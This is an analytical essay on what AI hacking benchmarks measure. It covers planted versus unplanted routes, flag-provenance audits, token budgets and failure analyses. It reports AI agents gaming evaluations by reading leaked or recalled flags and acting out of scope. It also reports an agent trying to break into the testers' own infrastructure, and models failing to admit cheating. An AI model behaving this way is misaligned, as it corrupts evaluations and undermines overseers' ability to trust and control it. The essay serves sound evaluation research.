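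- The systems' security updates dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the network could have contained flaws that software makers had already fixed.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, although most organisations now use them.
- It also had no real users and no old systems left running by accident. This probably made the test harder, because a real company offers more forgotten accounts and machines to find.
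- The goal was narrow. Recovering one hash doesn't show that a model could keep its access or do damage afterwards.
- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. This matters for predicting what a member of the public could do with them, but not for deciding which skill the test measures.

AISI considers its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the findings don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI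 Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports.

Comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones also doesn't show how much a planted path helps, because Zero Energy both lacks a planted path and has much stronger defences. If a model completes The Last Ones but fails on Zero Energy, either difference could be responsible. To separate them, AISI would need a hardened range with a planted path, or a weakly defended one without a planted path. Zero Energy does show that some models don't need a planted path.

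### Two models on Irregular's tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers another comparison between planted and unplanted targets. Working with OpenAI, Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on three of its suites: CyScenarioBench, FrontierCyber and a set of short tasks in three areas. Unlike CyScenarioBench, FrontierCyber gives the agent a goal and current software and hardware, with no planted vulnerability or prepared route.

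| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. GPT-5.6 Sol's average is 27% here but was 28% in Irregular's earlier post on that model, presumably because that post covered 11 scenarios.

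Astra's gains over Sol look similar on CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber. On CyScenarioBench, Sol had 0.37 successes for every failure and Astra had 1.44, or 3.9 times as many. On FrontierCyber, Sol had 0.18 and Astra had 0.61, or 3.5 times as many. A defender of CyScenarioBench might take this as evidence that its planted scenarios measure the same ability as FrontierCyber's unplanted challenges.

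With only two models, though, that inference doesn't work. Any two tests on which the newer model does better will correlate perfectly, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. If GPT-6 Astra were also better at spelling, a spelling test would correlate perfectly with FrontierCyber too. The similar factors add little evidence, since one score is an average over repeated attempts and the other is a count of challenges solved.

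GPT-6 Astra's large gain on FrontierCyber, where designers hid nothing, shows that the model got better at something other than guessing where designers hide things. If OpenAI had only made it better at such guessing, perhaps by training it on many simulated companies, it would have improved on CyScenarioBench but not on FrontierCyber. However, the gain on FrontierCyber doesn't show that this other improvement caused the gain on CyScenarioBench.

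Small errors that add up over many steps could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time on the short network attack tasks but only 27% of the time on the long scenarios. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the scenarios require planning and judgement that the short tasks don't, which would support Irregular's emphasis on orchestration. If each step succeeds 94% of the time and any failure ends the run, a 21-step scenario succeeds 27% of the time (0.94²¹). Raising the success rate per step to 97.5% raises the success rate for the scenario to 59% (0.975²¹). These results match the two CyScenarioBench averages, so the difference between the averages could arise without any change in how well the model reasons.

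A 97.5% success rate is also compatible with the perfect score on the short tasks, because thirty attempts at that rate would all succeed about 47% of the time. Real scenarios allow second attempts, and their steps aren't all network attacks, so this calculation is not a serious model of CyScenarioBench. It only shows that the two models' scores on the network attack tasks and on CyScenarioBench can be explained without an improvement in reasoning.

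FrontierCyber avoids the objection about planted paths, but it is still an imperfect test of reasoning. Depending on the challenge, an agent may succeed by exploiting a known vulnerability, which can draw on recall and recognition. Its targets are also software and devices rather than companies with wikis and careless staff, so it differs from CyScenarioBench in the type of weakness as well as in whether the weakness was planted.

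Irregular sorts its challenges by how hard it predicts they will be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. Hard challenges were apparently no harder than Medium ones for these two models, so it is difficult to treat success on a Hard challenge as a sign of deeper reasoning.

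One of Irregular's case studies is more useful than the totals. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw on an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission only to read text messages alter or delete them. The model reverse-engineered the relevant system components, tried the attack on databases it had created, and used it on the target message only after confirming that it worked. An agent working through a list would have no reason to test the attack on its own data first. The model seems to have understood the mechanism well enough to build a reasonably accurate copy of the situation.

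### What counts as hardened

Irregular concluded in its September assessment that the capabilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." Less than three months later, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. Both organisations name the model as GPT-6 Astra, so general improvement in the model can't explain the difference.

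The most likely explanation is that they mean different things by "hardened". For a browser or a phone, hardening means putting several layers of protection around one product. In Irregular's browser case study, the testers had switched off one such layer, the sandbox that contains an attack. Under ordinary settings, a full attack would have needed a second flaw to escape it. For a company network, hardening means securing many machines and the connections between them, and one oversight can undo much of that work. Zero Energy had such an oversight in its router. Zero Energy also lacked some Windows protections and recent updates, so Irregular might not have called it fully hardened.

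The definition matters in practice because OpenAI uses the same word in its safety rules. Under those rules, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions. The first is developing working attacks on unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is devising and carrying out new strategies against hardened targets, from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". Irregular's statement suggests that GPT-6 Astra fell short on the hardest individual products. AISI's result is much closer to the second condition, since the agents had a goal and no route, though the network was simulated and had no human defenders. OpenAI places both Astra models at the Critical level.

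In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The outside start will show whether the Astra models can get in without relying on the router. Comparing the two will also show how much of the difficulty is in getting in and how much is in the steps that follow.

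## What a captured flag proves

A flag checker only compares two strings. If they match, the run counts as a success, whether the agent followed the designers' route, used an accident like Zero Energy's router error, or read the answer in a file the testers forgot to delete. Teachers of human hackers have the same problem. *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (2021) describes software that records the commands students type, because flags alone don't show how a student approached an exercise. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports that some competition entries contained a script that did sensible intermediate work and then printed a ready-made flag. The judges couldn't tell whether the agent had worked out the flag or it came from a public write-up.

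Suppose a scenario has two ways in. The designers' route takes reasoning, and the agent completes it in 20% of runs. The other is a password on a page the designers forgot about, which the agent finds in 50% of runs. If the two are independent, the agent succeeds in 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of runs. A newer model then scores 70%. It may have doubled its success on the designers' route to 40%, since 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Or it may only have become better at finding the forgotten page, which it now does in 62.5% of runs, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.375 is also 70%. Nobody could tell from the score which had happened.

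Environments full of leaks make this worse, because an accidental leak looks like a planted one. If a task is to break a cipher and the agent finds the answer in a readable text file, it plainly hasn't broken the cipher. But in a simulated company, a password in a settings file may be a clue that the designers planted, a mistake they made while building the company, or a leftover from the software that runs the test. In all three cases, the trace shows the agent opening the file, reading the password and logging in.

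### How CTF-Abacus works

In August 2026 Milner and colleagues published CTF-Abacus, a method that uses traces to determine where each flag came from. They ran six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four benchmarks, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Three of the models were American (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2). Of the 1,435 attempts, 47 were unusable, and a correct flag appeared in 1,056 of the rest.

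The agents worked in a harness that splits each job between a planner and several helpers, so the method first merges their records into one chronological sequence. A judge model then labels every step with a technique and a phase. The phases come from a professional standard for penetration tests and run from preparation through information gathering, vulnerability analysis and exploitation to post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after getting in.

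Next, the method locates two events. One is the flag's first appearance, which a program can find by searching for the string. The other is the first real exploit, the earliest step that genuinely attacks the target, and this the judge has to infer. The flag's origin follows from where it first appeared and what came before:

| Where the flag first appears | Real exploit before it? | Origin |
|---|---|---|
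| In output from the target | Yes | Genuine solve |
| In output from the target | No | Undemonstrated exploit |
| In an outside source, such as a write-up | Not relevant | Looked up |
| Only in the agent's written reasoning | Not relevant | People decide |

Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every attempt separately. Using both was a precaution against a judge favouring models from its own family, a fair worry because Claude Opus 4.8 was also being tested. The main results use Claude's labels. Security researchers then judged 92 runs again without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with the method on 93.5% of genuine solves and 86.7% of undemonstrated exploits.

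People also judged the 127 flags that appeared only in an agent's reasoning. They found that the agent had worked out 115, recalled nine and guessed one by luck, and that one had leaked. They couldn't settle the last one.

### Exposed, derived and recalled flags

Of the 1,056 flags, 72.9% followed a demonstrated exploit. The agent had derived another 10.9% in its reasoning, and the remaining 16.2% (171 flags) had neither kind of support.

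The agent came across 151 of those 171 unsupported flags because the environment exposed them, and it recalled or looked up only 17. This matters for Irregular's argument. The challenges were public, so recall should have been especially likely, yet keeping them secret would have prevented only the 17. Recall may have played a larger part than these counts suggest, because a solve that relies on a remembered method can look genuine.

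Milner and colleagues describe two of the 17 in detail, and in both the agent couldn't use the intended route. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was meant to examine, so it called the challenge "well-known" and wrote down the flag. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and found the organisers' solution in a public code repository. Scoring by the flag alone would count both tasks as solved, even though neither was working at the time.

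Milner and colleagues also calculate a stricter score that counts only flags obtained through an executed attack, which excludes all 115 derived flags. This is defensible in a test of hacking but nearly backwards in a test of reasoning, because an agent that works out a flag from a program's code has had to reason, while one that runs a familiar attack may not have.

The share of genuine solves ranged from 62 to 87% depending on the benchmark. The figures below are medians across the six models:

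| Benchmark | Runs that recovered a flag | Flags that followed an exploit | Techniques used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 6.5 |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 5.5 |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 2.5 |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 9.0 |

The agents used the widest range of techniques on Cybench and recovered the fewest flags there. Milner and colleagues interpret this as thrashing and conclude that a broad repertoire isn't skill. If trying more techniques helped so little, that would count against enumeration. But Cybench's tasks may simply be harder, and an agent that fails at a hard task has time to try many techniques. Comparing results across four benchmarks isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require comparing agents on the same task to see whether those that tried more techniques did worse.

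### Effort, depth and rank

Reconnaissance took 52% of all steps, compared with 19% for vulnerability analysis and 15% for exploitation. These were short puzzles, and reconnaissance would presumably take a larger share in a company with hundreds of pages. But the share of steps doesn't show what decided the outcome, because an inference that takes one step can save the agent a hundred.

The variety of techniques in each phase is more informative. Agents used about 12 techniques in reconnaissance and 42 in vulnerability analysis, weighted by how often they used each one. They gathered information in much the same way whatever the task, but their methods diverged when they had to interpret what they had found. One would expect reasoning to occur at that stage, though recognition would also help most there.

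Runs that got a flag without a demonstrated exploit reached an average of 2.8 on the five-phase scale, between information gathering and vulnerability analysis, while genuine solves averaged 4.3. Only 42% of the runs without a demonstrated exploit reached the exploitation phase, compared with 89% of genuine solves. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a genuine solve accounts for part of this gap. Even so, many agents seem to have come across the flag while they were still looking around, and in those runs enumeration was enough.

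When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with an executed attack behind them, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper calls these figures percentages, but that doesn't fit its totals, in which agents recovered a flag in 76% of usable runs and executed an attack for it in 55%. The order of the models also changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on Hack The Box, where the old order did not predict the new one.

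All six models lost about the same amount, so the results don't show that some rely on shortcuts much more than others. Their scores are also so close that a small change can reorder them. Differences between models explained about 0.2% of the variation in the corrections, no more than chance would, while differences between benchmarks explained 3.7%. The shortcuts therefore seem to depend mainly on the test, and a correction measured on one benchmark can't be applied to another. To estimate how many of the successes on CyScenarioBench were shortcuts, Irregular would have to examine its own traces.

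One agent can need an attack to solve a challenge that another solves just by looking carefully. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, all recovered flags had an executed attack behind them in 46.4%, none did in 13.3%, and the models differed in 40.3%. If derived flags also count as supported, the models still differed in 33.2%.

Milner and colleagues tried to sort the flags without reconstructing whole runs, using a detector that looks for telltale words in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it could not tell them apart. The same command, such as one that reads the text inside a program file, can be proper analysis or an accidental discovery, depending on what the agent had already learned.

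### From puzzles to a company full of leaks

These four benchmarks consist mostly of short public puzzles. Agents needed only 2.5 techniques on InterCode-CTF, and none of the tasks resembles a network with dozens of servers and an internal wiki. In a longer attack, a single exposed flag may be less likely to end the whole run, but designers can also leave one by accident in many more places.

A demonstrated exploit doesn't prove that the agent reasoned. An agent that tries every password on every login and an agent that recognises a manufacturer's login page both attack the target before they reach the flag, so CTF-Abacus would presumably credit both with a genuine solve. The method is designed to distinguish exploits from shortcuts. It shows that at least 16% of these flags don't demonstrate hacking skill, but it doesn't measure how much of the other 84% shows reasoning.

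It might not reliably make even the distinction it was built for when applied to a simulated company. The intended route there can consist entirely of reading pages and logging in with the credentials they contain, so a judge that looks for an attack before the flag might find none and mark down an agent that followed that route. Milner and colleagues didn't give their judges reference solutions. They concede that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on trivial or faulty challenges, but they think substantive tasks avoid this problem. It would probably come up constantly in a company full of planted leaks.

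Giving reviewers the intended solution is a partial remedy. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the standards institute NIST, reports that CAISI's model reviewers wrongly flagged legitimate solutions as unintended, particularly on capture-the-flag tasks, because designers hide flags in so many ways. The reviewers became much more reliable once they were given the intended solution. Irregular's attack trees would work well for this, since they list the designers' routes step by step.

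### What AISI and CAISI found

AISI and CAISI have searched their records for agents that reached a goal by means the testers hadn't intended. They call this cheating, though AISI doesn't use the word to imply that the model means to deceive.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, say that a model cheats when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation". They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent accesses information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs for Cybench and at least 4.80% for an internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known software flaws. On a coding benchmark, the rates were 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming.

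Those rates are much lower than the 31.0% of Cybench flags that lacked support in Milner and colleagues' audit. Part of the difference is that CAISI's percentages are shares of all runs, while the 31.0% is a share of recovered flags. Agents in the audit recovered a flag in about 36% of Cybench runs, so roughly 11% of all runs produced an unsupported flag. The rest of the difference probably comes from what each team looked for. CAISI's rate for Cybench covers flags and walkthroughs that agents found on the internet, while Milner and colleagues counted any flag that the target revealed without an attack. The audit also used newer models.

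CAISI also encountered exposed flags, and reports that agents found a Cybench solution in a settings file that testers had accidentally left within reach. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For instance, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed right. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, which agrees with the audit's finding that shortcuts depend mostly on the test.

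AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts by AI models to act out of scope or break the rules in AISI's hacking tests. A model reviewed the test traces to find these attempts. All five models in the comparison made them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds, because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts. More capable models didn't try to cheat more often.

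The attempts to cheat don't necessarily inflate AISI's published scores by these amounts, because attempts can fail and staff can discard those that succeed. AISI says its staff read the traces behind its published results by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in them.

Asking the agent what it did wouldn't have replaced that work. According to AISI, models didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little more helpful. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87%. Testers have to look at what the agent did and saw to learn where a flag came from, just as they do to find signs of reasoning in a trace.

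### Whose intent decides

A hacking test measures the right thing only if the agent solves it the way the evaluator intended. If the designers meant the agent to connect facts from three pages and it found the answer on one, the score doesn't reflect the ability they wanted to measure, even if the agent didn't know it was taking a shortcut. An agent that finds a password in a leftover file may have every reason to think the file belongs to the simulated company, and calling this cheating can seem unfair when no rule forbade it. NIST's *Background* to CAISI's findings accepts this, but treats it as a separate issue, because whether a model understood that it was breaking the spirit of a task affects how far to trust the model.

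This is again a problem of construct validity. If an Irregular scenario is intended to measure reasoning, an agent that succeeds by pure enumeration has exploited a gap between the intent and the implementation, even if it used only leaks that the designers planted. By Hamin and Edelman's definition, the run would then be invalid as a measurement. The fault would be in the scenario's design, and the agent would not be cheating in the ordinary sense, since Irregular itself says that its environments require enumeration.

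AISI's definition wouldn't cover that case, because it only covers actions that are out of scope or against the rules. It also wouldn't normally cover an accidental leak inside the simulated company, since searching the company is the task. AISI's definition is better for testing whether a model stays within limits, and CAISI's is better for interpreting a score.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which tests AI models, separate the two questions. They studied benchmarks made up mostly of coding and other computer tasks. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect a real solution. They call it a violation only if the trace also shows how the agent got around the task, that it chose to do so, and that this mattered for the grade.

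On one coding benchmark, they found violations on 73% of the compared tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed and on 11% of those that its successor, Fable 5.1, passed. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks, and on 12 of those they had caught Fable 5 in a violation. So the newer model's raw score fell largely because it took fewer shortcuts. The exact rates are uncertain because the test conditions weren't identical for all models. But comparing only the raw scores would have been unfair to Fable 5.1, because it would have looked worse at coding.

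### When an unplanned leak should count

Many hackers would object to discounting a success because the designers hadn't planned it, since a skilled attacker looks for exactly what the defenders overlooked. Organisers of human competitions broadly agree. The rCTF guide *During the CTF* advises them to generally leave a challenge alone once a team has solved it, even if another team later finds an unintended solution. Organisers can publish a "revenge" challenge instead.

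*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 898 real software flaws. Each task gives the agent a known flaw and asks for a working attack that captures a flag. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used the intended flaw for only 120. The researchers consider the unplanned successes an important sign of capability, but their main score counts only the intended ones. They argue that real software often contains easier flaws than the one being tested, some of which agents may already know about, and that a fixed target allows a controlled comparison. Counting only intended solutions widens Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 16 to 37.

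Deciding which flaw an agent had used was fairly easy there, because the task names the flaw. One model judge matched the experts' labels on all 58 labelled runs, and the other matched them on 56. A simulated company has no single named flaw to compare with, so the same accuracy would be surprising in that setting.

A benchmark can also use different rules for different parts. On its web tasks, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for exploiting an unlisted flaw, even one of the right type. Agents found real flaws outside the list, including a previously unknown one in the program ComfyUI, so the web score probably understates what they can break into. In the simulated networks, the verifier checks only whether the agent has left a marker on a machine, so it would seem to accept any route there. The web score is still the easier of the two to interpret.

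When the purpose is to predict break-ins, unplanned leaks should count if they belong to the target. This can be checked by asking whether the leak could exist if the simulated company were real. A forgotten password on its wiki passes, and so does Zero Energy's router error, because real companies make both mistakes. The settings file with the Cybench flag and a published solution to the exercise both fail, because no real company keeps a testing program's answers on its servers.

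An attack on the testers' own systems is harder to interpret. In one AISI test, a setup mistake made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. The attempt is evidence of what the model would try on a real network, arguably better evidence than a simulation provides, and testers should report it. But even a successful attack wouldn't have shown that the model could solve the scenario.

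Whether anyone planned the leak matters less when the purpose is to measure reasoning. An agent can find a planted or forgotten password either by opening every page or by inference, so evaluators should judge the result by the steps the trace shows before the discovery. An unplanned route is stronger evidence in one respect, because the agent can't have found it by guessing what the designers would hide.

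Wang and colleagues saw two patterns in the unplanned successes. More often, an agent studying the given flaw noticed a stronger one nearby and switched to it, which may have required only recognition. In rarer cases, the agent concluded that the given flaw couldn't be exploited and looked for new ones, sometimes by auditing the source code. Dropping a plan because of evidence is a sign of reasoning, and nobody had prepared a second route for the agent to find. A score that counts only the intended flaw excludes these runs, even though they may be better evidence of reasoning than many of the successes it includes.

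An accidental leak can also let an agent skip the rest of a scenario. If the designers built a five-step route and the agent found the final password on a forgotten page, the break-in counts, but the run contains no information about those five steps. Testers can deal with this by reporting both totals, as Wang and colleagues do, and by closing the leak and running the agent again, much as a revenge challenge does. But Luo and colleagues found that after they blocked the route an agent had used, the protected information was sometimes still reachable by another, so they tested each repair with fresh runs and audited those as well.

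## Where runs fail, and what a larger budget buys

Failed runs also help to show what a test measures. Agents should fail a test of enumeration because they never find the facts they need, and a test of reasoning because they find those facts but don't work out what they imply. An agent can also work out what the facts imply and then carry out the attack badly, which was by far the most common failure in Koyalwar's audit of small web applications.

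### Clues that agents saw and ignored

*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 36 web challenges from old public competitions. The agents clicked and typed on a screen as a person would, and had a standard set of security tools. They could operate the websites but rarely broke into them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four of the 36 challenges, and three of the six models solved none. Newer models have since replaced all six. Eight of the challenges came from Cybench. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench tasks, working from a command line.

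Ren and colleagues describe eight kinds of failure, and several are failures of enumeration. For example, agents skipped the systematic search for hidden folders or scanned a server too narrowly to learn which services it ran. In other runs they found a clue, such as a file listing pages that search engines should skip, but didn't use it. They also lost their login sessions and reran the same tool with nearly the same settings, which looks more like carelessness than a failure to search or to use a clue.

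Ren and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness was reasoning, planning and tool use rather than perception, because three ways of presenting the screen produced similar scores. But the scores were so low that a difference would have been hard to detect. The best model solved three challenges with one format and four with each of the others. The researchers also don't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so their list doesn't show whether agents more often missed clues or ignored them.

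### Two hundred failed attempts

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five published hacking agents on three sets of targets. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4; newer models have since replaced all four. Two researchers then sorted 200 failed traces, 40 from each agent, by cause.

In 42% of the failures, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58%, it had adequate tools but planned badly or lost track of what it knew. The last column of the table is an interpretation that Deng and colleagues don't make.

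| What went wrong | Share of failures | Skill that was probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% | Execution |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | Execution or noticing |
| Forgot something found earlier | 18% | Bookkeeping |
| Committed to one route too early | 16% | Enumeration |
| Kept looking and never acted | 12% | Possibly reasoning |
| Completed stages but didn't join them up | 12% | Possibly reasoning |

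On this reading, in at most about a quarter of the failures, an agent found information but didn't see what it implied. The true share may be lower, because agents sometimes failed to connect the stages of an attack after losing information from an earlier stage.

The mix of failures depended on the length of the task. On XBOW's web challenges, which typically take one to three steps, better tools would have resolved 68% of the failures. On a network of five Windows machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted whatever tools the agent had. This supports Irregular's view that long scenarios require something that short tasks don't.

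Deng and colleagues built a new agent, PentestGPT v2, that scores the difficulty of each possible route. The score combines the estimated number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, the success of earlier attempts on that route, and how much of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) is already full. If the score stays high after three attempts, the agent abandons the route. Adding this assessment cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27% and left the rate of tool and knowledge failures unchanged.

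A largely mechanical rule for when to give up removed more than half of what had looked like poor planning. On a set of 13 single machines, PentestGPT v2's enumeration was better organised than the original PentestGPT's. It explored 7.8 branches on average instead of 3.2, and changed route after 5.1 steps instead of 12.4. With GPT-5.2, the agent broke into four of the five Windows machines when it kept a separate store of the passwords and machines it had found, and three when it didn't, though one machine is a small difference.

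The rule helped on one of the single machines but not on another. On the first, the original agent obtained scrambled passwords, tried 47 times to recover them and never considered another way in. PentestGPT v2 abandoned that approach, looked up the unusual form of one scrambled password in its reference library and found a documented weakness. The other machine used a custom, undocumented protocol, and PentestGPT v2 gave up after three failed attempts, as its rule required. On these two machines, its success depended on matching a detail to something already known, which fits Deng and colleagues' conclusion that their method improves the search through known attacks but doesn't help an agent invent new ones.

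### Finding a value and using it

Sorting traces after a run takes judgement, because an agent that never mentions a clue may have missed it or thought it useless. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of that judgement by designing tasks that record when the agent first sees the information it needs. In their main task, an agent must find a randomly generated value in a settings file, complete 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value to reach the final result. The scoring program counts the value as found only if the exact value appears in what the agent saw.

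In a first trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only five. The task was to remember a value and use it later, but Flash saw the value in only six runs, and it succeeded in five of those. This suggests that Flash failed mostly because it didn't see the value, not because it couldn't remember or use it.

In the traces, Flash seemed to keep trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring the others. To test this, the researchers generated 92 versions of the task with eight intermediate actions. Flash attempted each version three times: once with no message, once with a hint about which services used which protocol, and once with an irrelevant message of the same length. The hint didn't reveal the value or the file, but Flash saw the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5% with the irrelevant message. For this model, the task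 mainly tested whether it could find the value.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment, unchanged, with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, with irrelevant message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Saw the value, with hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Completed the task, with irrelevant message | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
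| Completed the task after seeing the value, all valid runs | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

The newer model almost always found the value when it had no hint, but it completed the task less often. The hint also made it worse at finding the value, and the researchers don't know why. The same task therefore tested one model's ability to find the value but tested something else in its successor. This complicates any general claim about what a hacking benchmark measures, including Irregular's. Even if CyScenarioBench tested mainly enumeration in 2025, it might test something else in newer models, and the reverse is also possible.

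Failures after the agent found the value needn't reflect poor reasoning. The agent still had to remember the value and follow a sequence of actions, which takes memory and care more than inference. Shao and colleagues haven't identified the cause of these failures. The experiment also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which could have hurt a newer model if it tends to write more before it acts.

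Another of the tasks comes closer to testing reasoning. The agent's preferred route returns an unclear result, and retrying it would help show whether the problem is temporary. In 20 runs, neither Gemini 2.5 model reached the checkpoint that would have recorded a second unclear result. They generally switched to another route instead. This was sensible, since it usually worked, but it meant the task couldn't show whether they would investigate an unclear result when they had to.

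### Ten times the tokens

An agent can also fail because it runs out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular that tested larger token budgets on a selection of AISI's private single-skill tasks. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks became solvable only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

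In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add an average of about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

Larger budgets helped older models less, because they soon lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models compared on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

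The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, needs even more tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each attempt had up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off. The later version was already completing most of the steps.

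The budget also affects how fast hacking ability seems to be growing. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The estimates for long tasks are rough because, as AISI acknowledged in earlier work, it had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more.

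### Looking longer or thinking longer

Extra tokens let an agent open more pages, try more passwords and follow a longer chain of inference. The rising scores are evidence that the tests measure enumeration if agents use the tokens mainly to check more pages and passwords, but they favour Irregular's claim if agents use them mainly for longer inference.

The logarithmic curve is consistent with both enumeration and reasoning. Suppose a benchmark has 70 tasks, of which ten need between 1 and 2 million tokens, ten need between 2 and 4 million, and so on up to 128 million. An agent will then solve ten more tasks each time its budget doubles, whether it spends the tokens opening pages or working out what they mean. AISI explains its smooth curves in much the same way. It found that the minimum number of tokens used in a successful run was higher for tasks that would take a skilled person longer.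 But people, too, may take a long time over a task because there is a lot to search or because there is a lot to work out.

The size of the budget doesn't show how much an agent searched, either. The budget includes what the model reads, and an agent rereads its recent history before each action. If that history averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens allows about 1,000 actions, or 31 for each step of The Last Ones. An agent that opened one page per action would see only about 1,000 pages, but one action can also start a program that checks thousands of pages, so 1,000 actions may be plenty.

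Pure enumeration can succeed in one long run where several short runs fail, because the agent keeps what it has found. Success that appears only in long runs is therefore not enough to show sustained reasoning. In the company with 200 places to look, one agent that opens all 200 will find all three facts. Four agents that each open 50 at random, without sharing what they find, each have about a 1.5% chance of finding all three, or about 6% between them. The Last Ones' threshold of 30 million tokens could have the same explanation.

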